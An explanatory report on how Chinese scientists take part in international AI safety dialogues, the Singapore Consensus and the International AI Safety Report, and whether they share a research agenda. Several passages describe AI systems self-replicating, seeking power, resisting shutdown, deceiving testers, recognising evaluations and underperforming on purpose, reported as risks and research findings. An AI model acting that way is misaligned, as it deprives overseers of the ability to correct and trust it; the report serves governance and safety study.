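# Chinese scientists in international AI safety dialogues and reports

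## The three processes and who takes part from China

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Since 2023 scientists from China have worked on the subject with colleagues from North America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia through three international processes. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings of scientists and governance experts that each end in a signed statement. The Singapore Consensus is a list of technical research priorities from a conference in Singapore, with editions in 2025 and 2026. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it with the support of governments.

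Each process produces a text that lists Chinese participants, but their roles differ. An IDAIS signatory endorses a finished statement. A Singapore contributor comments on a draft, and an adviser to the Report gives feedback that its writers may leave out.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao and Bengio both hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Yao is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information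 Sciences and its College of AI. Zhang is founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the search company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and is now independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS page on FAR.AI's website. One of its funders, the US charity the Packard Foundation, records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Partners change with the venue. The Berggruen Institute helped to host the Venice meeting in September 2024, as FAR.AI announced in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The partners for the Shanghai meeting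 in July 2025 were two Chinese institutions, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Participants write the statement at the meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they spent the first day on technical and governance discussions and agreed on a text based on them. On the second day, they presented its proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In London in April 2026, they drafted and signed the statement during a three-day conference. The statements appear in English and Chinese. Tsinghua University's Chinese-language news item *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes both versions of the London statement and labels the English one the original.

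A signature therefore means that a person accepted a whole text, usually after two or more days of arguing about it. This is clearer assent than either of the other processes requires, but it places little obligation on the signatory's employer. The Ditchley Park and London statements consist of warnings and of recommendations to governments, developers and researchers, and neither commits the signatories or their institutions to any action.

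A few Chinese participants have signed several of the statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all five. Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and spoke about AI risk on Capitol Hill in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, though the organisers list no post beside the name. Zeng Yi signed the first three statements. In a March 2026 declaration, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, listed Zeng as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Brian Tse, who signed in Shanghai, founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and reports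 in English on Chinese developments. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which the laboratory co-hosted, but did not sign the statement.

The table counts signatories by the institution printed beside their names, and adds Fu Ying. The Ditchley Park figures come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, those for Beijing and Venice from FAR.AI's page, and those for Shanghai from a stored copy of the IDAIS website. That copy omits a Safe AI Forum manager from the Beijing list, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin from the Venice list. The two names for London come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

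| Meeting | Chinese signatories | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Two from Tsinghua; one each from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 25 | Three each from Tsinghua and BAAI; one each from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Fu Ying; four from business, among them the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok |
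| Venice, September 2024 | 12 of 33 | Five from Tsinghua, one of them also chief scientist of Zhipu AI; two each from BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; one each from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Fu Ying |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Five from Tsinghua; two each from Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research academy; a co-founder of the model developer StepFun; the chief executive of the AI security company RealAI; Brian Tse; Fu Ying |
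| London, April 2026 | At least 2 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua |

The totals include the organisers' staff, four of whom signed in Venice, so the Chinese share of the invited experts was somewhat higher than the fractions. In Beijing, Chinese signatories were the majority even including the staff.

Most of the Chinese signatories came from universities and research institutes, with more from Tsinghua than from any other institution. Few came from business, and fewer still after Beijing. The four business signatories in Beijing included an investor, Tian Suning, and the head of RealAI, so only two came from companies known for building large models. No one from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, three of China's main developers of models that anyone can download, signed any of the first four statements. Western businesses were similarly scarce, and the only employee of a leading American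 AI company to sign any of the four was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai.

### The Singapore Consensus

The two Singapore documents set out research topics but exclude policy research. They resulted from conferences for which the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, supplied organisers and writers. More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the first conference on 26 April 2025.

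Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) report that a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft of their first edition. The committee drew on the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas. The institutions they credit by name for those agendas were all American or British: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments. It aimed to capture "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

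A name on the contributor list thus means that the person took part and had a chance to object, not that they approved every item. Nobody was asked to sign. Both editions also state that contributors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers. A company name in the list, such as "Huawei" or "OpenAI", shows a contributor's affiliation and does not commit the company to anything.

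The second conference met on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the result and reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Chinese role was larger than in the first edition, though a head count would not show most of the change.

In 2025, two of the eight planning committee members, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, came from Chinese institutions, but none of the five writing coordinators did. Another 13 people from Chinese institutions were individual contributors: six from Tsinghua, two each from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and one from BAAI. They included Zeng Yi, as well as Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. None of the 13 worked for a Chinese company, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft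 and OpenAI all had staff among the contributors.

In 2026, five of the steering committee's 14 members came from Chinese institutions: Xue, Zhang, Yao, Zhou Bowen and Tse. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. Ng was also a writing coordinator and worked in the secretariat. The number of ordinary contributors from Chinese institutions rose only from 13 to 14, but their employers were different. Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei and RealAI had one person each, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had four and CAICT had two. The other three came from Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities.

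People from a Beijing organisation now had writing roles, whereas a year earlier Chinese participants below the committee had only commented on what others wrote. Chinese companies were now represented too, though DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have no one on either list. The lists don't show how senior the company contributors are or how much any of them changed the draft.

### The International AI Safety Report

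The British government commissioned the Report from Bengio after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on principles and procedures. The second edition followed in February 2026.

Governments take part in the Report through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the summit may nominate one person, as may the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The nominees have no vote on the text. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition, and a consolidated draft then went to the panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers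 took up comments where they thought it appropriate and had full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any adviser, writer or supporting government. The writers make no policy recommendations.

China has had a place on the panel throughout the period for which lists exist. In the membership list that the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice gives as of 4 July 2025, about midway between the two editions, the Chinese nominee is Zeng Yi. The 2026 edition names China among the nominating countries but prints no individual nominees, and refers readers to the project's website for them. (The United States had a nominee in July 2025 and is missing from the 2026 list of countries.)

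Other Chinese participants contributed to Bengio's Report. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Ng is one of the 24 members of its writing group, and so had the most direct role in the wording of anyone from a Chinese institution. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none was Chinese. By this measure, the Report has less contact with Chinese industry than the Singapore Consensus, which followed five months later.

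Advising on the Report is the weakest evidence of agreement from any of the three processes. An adviser may have objected to a passage and been overruled, and the published text would not show it. The advisers' participation does show that Chinese scientists, one of them a government's nominee, were willing to work on a shared account of the evidence and to let their names appear with it.

### A small circle

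The three processes also share many participants. Bengio helped to found IDAIS, sat on both Singapore committees and chairs the Report. Casper and Mindermann worked on both the Singapore documents and the Report. On the Chinese side, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and the staff of Concordia AI appear in all three. The similar texts therefore largely record the views of one circle of well-connected researchers, rather than three separate samples of scientific opinion in China. How far that circle represents Chinese laboratories is a separate question. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as co-chair and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* and the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Neither Singapore edition lists Song or Wang, so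 the panel reaches a little beyond the circle.

### Three degrees of a shared research agenda

People use "shared research agenda" to mean different things. In the least demanding sense, two groups of scientists share an agenda if they agree on which problems matter. Both might say, for example, that researchers need better ways to detect deception by AI systems. Signed statements and jointly written lists are good evidence of this agreement.

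Agreement in a stronger sense also covers which problems should come first and how to work on them. Scientists who accept the same list of twenty problems may still disagree about which three should get most of the money, or about what kind of test would show progress on any of them. A joint document is evidence of this stronger agreement only to the extent that it includes a ranking of the problems and commitments to particular approaches.

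The most demanding sense is joint work, or work that each side does in a form the other can check. The names on a document are weak evidence of such work. The evidence has to come from papers with authors in both countries, tests that laboratories on both sides run, and safety results that companies publish in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

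## The case that the agenda is shared

The officials who organised the Singapore conferences make the case for a shared agenda most directly. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, representatives of the Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote that the core aim of the first Consensus was "a practical, shared research agenda", and that they hoped it would also give countries a common language for working together. In the second edition of the Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reported "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities". They added that treating AI as a race between great powers serves no country's population.

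Participants in the dialogues have said much the same. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, quotes Bengio as saying that the leading AI countries "need to collaborate" to understand and reduce the risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the Shanghai meeting as evidence of a growing consensus between Chinese and international experts on how severe extreme AI risks are. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so this is a participant's judgement.

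Support from a critic of American AI policy is stronger evidence that the agenda is shared. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of US industrial policy. Dong nevertheless wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as "a collective scientific endeavor". They would decide together which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how outsiders could check a model without seeing its parameters. Dong compares this to Cold War arms control, in which rivals used seismic monitoring and satellite images to check on each other before they trusted each other.

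### Five statements in order

At Ditchley Park in October 2023, the participants jointly warned that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters, that AI might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. In a statement published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they asked governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They briefly called for research to make systems follow their designers' intent and social norms, withstand attackers and rare failures, and remain under sufficient human control. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but did not say what the lines should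 be.

Five months later, in Beijing, they supplied a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- Replication or improvement: no system should have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability falls under the same rule.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that acquired money or computing power its task did not need might be an example.
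- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A system could cross this line just by answering questions well.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. Without this rule the others would be hard to enforce, because a system could hide what it can do.

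Three of the five (replication, cyberattacks and deception) limit what a system can do, so a model could cross them before harming anyone. The signatories wanted researchers to turn all five into tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also proposed visiting-researcher programmes, one of the few direct calls in the series for scientists to work in each other's institutions.

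Participants at the September 2024 meeting in Venice asked who would enforce such red lines. The first of three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is for national safety authorities to meet through an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. The second is a "safety assurance framework", in which governments would set early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, for independent auditors to examine. Monitoring would continue after release.

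The third Venice proposal is for international funds to support research on ways to verify a developer's safety claims, and eventually those of another state, without exposing secrets. The methods would include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The proposal is close to what Dong proposed two years later, and it is the IDAIS proposal closest to joint work that each side can check.

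Published copies of the Venice text differ on the size of these funds. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) reproduces a version with an eventual target of a third of AI R&D, while a copy in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents has only "a significant fraction" of global spending. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, called the result the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI, but the meetings at Ditchley Park and Beijing had already produced joint statements. He also compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 and helped prepare the ground for several treaties. The comparison describes the organisers' ambition well, but IDAIS has not led to a treaty.

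In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had described loss of control only as a future danger. According to Concordia AI, the signatories demanded safety assurances from frontier developers, commitments to verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, and investment in AI that is safe by design. Much of this repeated the Venice and Beijing statements. The main changes were greater urgency and the insistence that red lines be verifiable.

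The London statement of April 2026 is mostly about a different danger, misuse by non-state actors. Its signatories expected that, within a year, non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had held, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They said that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility for coordination. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so the two governments have a reason to cooperate even if they do not trust each other.

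The London statement also has the most specific measures of the five. In the version that Tsinghua University published, the signatories called for each leading jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Developers and governments would agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and would write them into a legal compact. Such delays matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the parameters after people download them. For these models, the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological material from the data before training. They thought this filtering could slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but was not a lasting solution by itself. They asked researchers to measure how well it works at production scale and to publish their tools. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of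 the wider risks that the cyber threat should prompt people to prepare for.

The five statements are good evidence of agreement about which problems matter. Red lines, independent testing and loss of control recurred over two and a half years, and the proposals became more concrete. The statements are weaker evidence of agreement on research methods, because most of their recommendations are about what governments and companies should do.

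### The Singapore research lists

The two Singapore documents are about research itself. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is. One problem is how to build a "double-blind" test, in which the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. This would protect the developer's secrets and prevent it from preparing for the tests. Researchers know this is possible in principle, but they still need to work out how much access each kind of test requires and build the systems efficiently.

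Development covers how to specify, build and verify a trustworthy system, including how to make an open-weight model's safeguards resist tampering. In 2025 an attacker could often undo the best available protections with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data. Control covers what people can do once a system is running. Even an off-switch is hard to build, because a system may run on many machines at once or be driving a car when someone needs to stop it. Researchers have to find ways to shut it down everywhere and pass its critical tasks to something safe. The Ditchley Park signatories had demanded rapid shutdown of a system and its copies, and the Singapore contributors described the engineering this would take.

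In 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept this structure and added a fourth part on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures and misuse. Resilience had been a short subsection in 2025, and they made it a full part because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The research problems in this part include repairing software vulnerabilities faster, sharing incident reports, and identifying AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.

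They also named three priorities as critical in light of the past year:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and sexual abuse imagery;
- safety for open-weight models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones;
- tests and safeguards that still work when AI systems resist oversight.

The first two closely match the London statement of three months earlier, including the filtering of training data. The 2026 edition cites a 2025 experiment as some evidence for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, which made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models with safeguards added after training. By contrast, the best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood only several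 hundred steps of hostile retraining.

A companion document sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Three apply to design: least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability. Three apply to testing and deployment: validated deployment, resilience to attack, and stability when many agents interact. The remaining four apply to agents in operation: runtime assurance (checks while the agent works), interruptibility, legibility (people can follow what it is doing) and human oversight. For each principle, the writers compared official guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and looked for practices that several developers had adopted independently. They call their findings exploratory and say there is less agreement on agents than on older risks.

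The three priorities are the best evidence that the agreement extends beyond a list of topics. They identify some problems as more pressing than others, and the main report links each priority to particular lines of research. The evidence is limited, though, by the contributors' acknowledged disagreement about how to rank the research objectives.

### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions argue that competitors have reason to share some of this work because it falls within an area of mutual interest. Both use the analogy of Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. A crash damages confidence in flying generally, and an accident report does little to help a rival build a better aeroplane. The argument for AI is similar. Harm from one company's system can cross borders and turn the public against the whole industry, as the London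 signatories said Chernobyl did to nuclear power. If safety information prevents such harm and gives a rival little advantage, each side gains by sharing it, even without trusting the other.

The definition became more modest between the editions. Song and colleagues described research that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely". A year later, the definition referred to research with "minimal downside risks" for those who collaborate, though a company may still see no reason to do research that carries little risk to share.

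Much of the agenda fits the argument well. Filters that remove weapons instructions and child abuse images from training data are easy to share, and no developer gains from keeping that material. Incident reports most closely resemble the aviation case. Agreed risk thresholds and built-in hardware checks could also help every side, as long as the checks do not expose trade secrets.

The argument is weaker where safety research also makes AI more capable. Song and colleagues acknowledged one such case, in which a country may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but its methods for drawing out the model's most dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Defensive cyber research has a similar problem, because attackers can also use tools that find software flaws for repair.

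Scalable oversight is a harder case. It means using weaker AI systems, or several systems that argue with each other, to help people supervise a stronger one. If this lets people reliably judge work they could not have assessed alone, developers can also use those judgements to train more powerful models. Bengio and colleagues warn that oversight methods could help developers build systems beyond what humans can monitor. They urge caution about "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. Safety research on agents also has commercial value because doubts about reliability hold back sales, so a company that solved the problem would have good reason to keep the solution to itself.

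The aviation analogy therefore supports cooperation on incident data, filters, thresholds and verification. It does not show that rivals would share the methods needed to control very capable systems, even though participants in the dialogues have worried about loss of control since the first meeting.

### Loss of control: from a prohibition to research questions

The treatment of the risk that AI systems escape human control changed across four of the texts. The 2024 Beijing text set out prohibitions. Those on replication, power seeking and deception each described something a system would need to do to escape, but they left important words undefined, including "unduly" and "consistently".

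In the 2025 Singapore edition, Song and colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might give up control gradually, or a system might actively undermine it. They distinguished what a system can do from how often and why it does it, and listed abilities to measure, such as evading oversight, acquiring money or computing power, and doing AI research. They also proposed estimating how likely a given control method was to work. They acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was within a few years.

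In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a third condition for a system to undermine control. Besides the ability and the tendency to do so, it would need a setting that gave it the opportunity. That depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach from it and what it has permission to do. They also divided replication into steps. A model would have to obtain computing power, pass identity checks and copy its parameters to a new machine. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps. The report concluded that models could not yet reliably complete the whole sequence.

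By July 2026, the second Singapore edition could cite new experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown, some of them Chinese. One of the papers is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Bengio and colleagues treated these results as evidence about component abilities, which researchers can measure for a particular model, task and budget. They did not conclude from the results that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

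The table sets the Beijing prohibitions beside the research questions that correspond to them in the later texts.

| Beijing prohibition | Later research question | What a usable test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without human approval and assistance | Can a model obtain computing power, pass identity checks and copy its parameters? | A score at which safeguards become mandatory |
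| Improving itself without human approval and assistance | How much of a developer's AI research do AI systems do, and is automated safety work keeping up? | Basic agreed measures |
| Unduly increasing its power | Can an agent earn or seize money and computing power, and how often does it try? | A boundary between ordinary and undue gains |
| Consistently deceiving designers or regulators | Does a model recognise tests, underperform on purpose or hide its reasoning? | A test that the model cannot tell from real use |

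The wording became more testable, most clearly for replication, where an evaluator can now report which steps a model completes. But it is still unsettled what decision should follow from the result. In February 2026 the Report described it as difficult to say at what level of ability governments should require safeguards. In July the Singapore contributors still listed clear and usable red lines among the research problems, more than two years after the Beijing signatories had asked for them.

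Progress in research on deception has been mixed. Researchers can now measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but that recognition makes their other measurements less reliable. The 2026 Singapore edition gives the example of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. It found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being evaluated so often that it could not treat its results as reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

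## The case that the agreement is thin

Signatures show agreement only among the people the organisers invited. A sceptic can argue that IDAIS brought together scientists and former officials who already feared extreme risks, that the same few came back each time, and that they spoke only for themselves. If so, the statements might have read much the same whatever most Chinese AI researchers thought.

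### A minority with access

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from a study sympathetic to the people involved. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. It traces Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small number of scientists in the late 2010s and describes the group as still holding "a minority position" in 2025, when Chinese AI policy was mostly about growth and competitiveness.

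The minority is well connected in government, though. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, which call for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. They also give their warnings in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species, and said that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about it.

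Their main institutional achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, the idea followed from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes. In June 2024 the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. A month later the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for the next five years. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, some with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. CnAISDA launched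 in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, with Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as hosts.

In June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT did. Its website was only in English. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not tell which part of the government supported it. They suspected that the Chinese government mostly wanted to be included in international discussions.

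Some ideas from the dialogues did spread. CnAISDA's launch document calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, both of which Fu, Xue and Yao had endorsed at IDAIS meetings the year before. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may have influenced the leadership. The timing fits, but a simpler explanation also fits. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the leadership may have worried that a serious accident could start in a Chinese laboratory.

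The signatories are not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers, as the objection says, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are marginal, because their access to government is well documented. The Carnegie study leaves open how much they affect what Chinese laboratories research.

### Whose agenda it was

Sceptics can also look at where the Singapore list came from. Besides the first International AI Safety Report, Song and colleagues name 13 research frameworks as the raw material for the 2025 edition:

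- Five come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and NIST.
- Five are mainly Western research papers or databases: Anwar and colleagues on the foundations of language model safety, Hendrycks and colleagues on unsolved safety problems, Reuel and colleagues on technical governance, Weidinger and colleagues on harms from language models, and the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
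- One, a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, has Bengio as its first author and Yao among the co-authors.
- Two appear to be Chinese-led: a survey of AI alignment by Ji and colleagues and a review of trustworthy AI by Li and colleagues. (Alignment means making a system's behaviour and goals match what people intend.)

With sources like these, Chinese participants were mostly commenting on questions that others had framed. Zeng Yi and colleagues had, however, proposed a distinctly Chinese approach, which would replace one-way control of very capable systems with "co-alignment", in which humans and AI adapt to each other and eventually live in a symbiotic society. The 2025 edition cites this work in its short subsection on societal resilience, in a sentence about how institutions might adapt to autonomous AI.

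A researcher in Beijing can think an American paper has identified the right problem, and the survey by Ji and colleagues shows that Chinese scientists were working on alignment before the Singapore conference. But where the questions came from does weaken the inference that two research communities reached the same list independently.

A more serious weakness was that the list left out so little. Song and colleagues said they had tried to include the topics that researchers suggested, so a participant could accept the list without giving anything up. A funder with money for three projects could not have used it to choose among the dozens it listed as worthwhile.

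The 2026 edition partly addresses this, with more Chinese members on its steering and writing teams and three priorities marked as critical. The ranking was still loose, however. In a note for policymakers in the same edition, Bengio and colleagues list the research directions that experts "judge most urgent" within each of several areas, including cyberattacks, child safety, mental health and the reliability of agents, but they do not say which area should get less money if funds run short.

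People can name the same priority and still disagree about it. Safety for open-weight models was one of the three priorities, yet Fu Ying had publicly argued against Bengio on the subject in February 2025. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but she thought their transparency made problems easier to find, and she considered them safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Both positions are compatible with research on safeguards that survive tampering, but they lead to different decisions about whether to release a model before those safeguards exist.

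### What officials mean by control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have used it for several things. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments, but these were mainly about politically sensitive output. CnAISDA's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. In the versions of its launch document that Singer and colleagues reprint, the English text calls for early-warning "thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese text calls only for early warning, without the thresholds, which would require measurement.

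Xi gave the best evidence yet of official concern when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the translation quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". These measures closely follow those in the Politburo summary of April 2025, but the warning about loss of control was new.

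Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, explains what was new about the term "loss of control" (*shikong*) in Xi's Shanghai speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists. Chinese policy had long been that AI should be "controllable" (*kekong*), which could mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is more specific. Xi had used it in January 2026 about future technologies in general, but the Shanghai speech was the first time he is known to have used it about AI in particular.

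Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing as alignment researchers. She sees one hint that they might in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in how a model is built. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal treated human control much more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The difference could affect which research gets funded, since a government worried about flaws in models would pay for tests of deception and resistance to shutdown, while one worried about human judgement might pay for studies of education, work and dependence on machines.

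Two other contributors offer explanations that do not require a belief in rogue AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant issue while China's models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier, China has customers abroad to reassure, and Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, links Xi's interest in regulation to a wish for stability, and expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. If Schaefer is right, motives may matter less, because a regulator that fears disorder and a scientist who fears deception could both want to know whether a model can copy itself.

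The conference's official conclusions give the sceptics more support. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 points, and the first devoted to security risks is the seventh, after innovation, industrial use, open source, data, energy and employment. The statement says AI should remain "under human control" but does not mention models that deceive their testers or resist oversight. It is closer to the scientists' position on agents, saying they should have clear limits on their authority and mechanisms for tracing their behaviour. The Singapore principles on least privilege and traceable identity, published the same month, are much the same.

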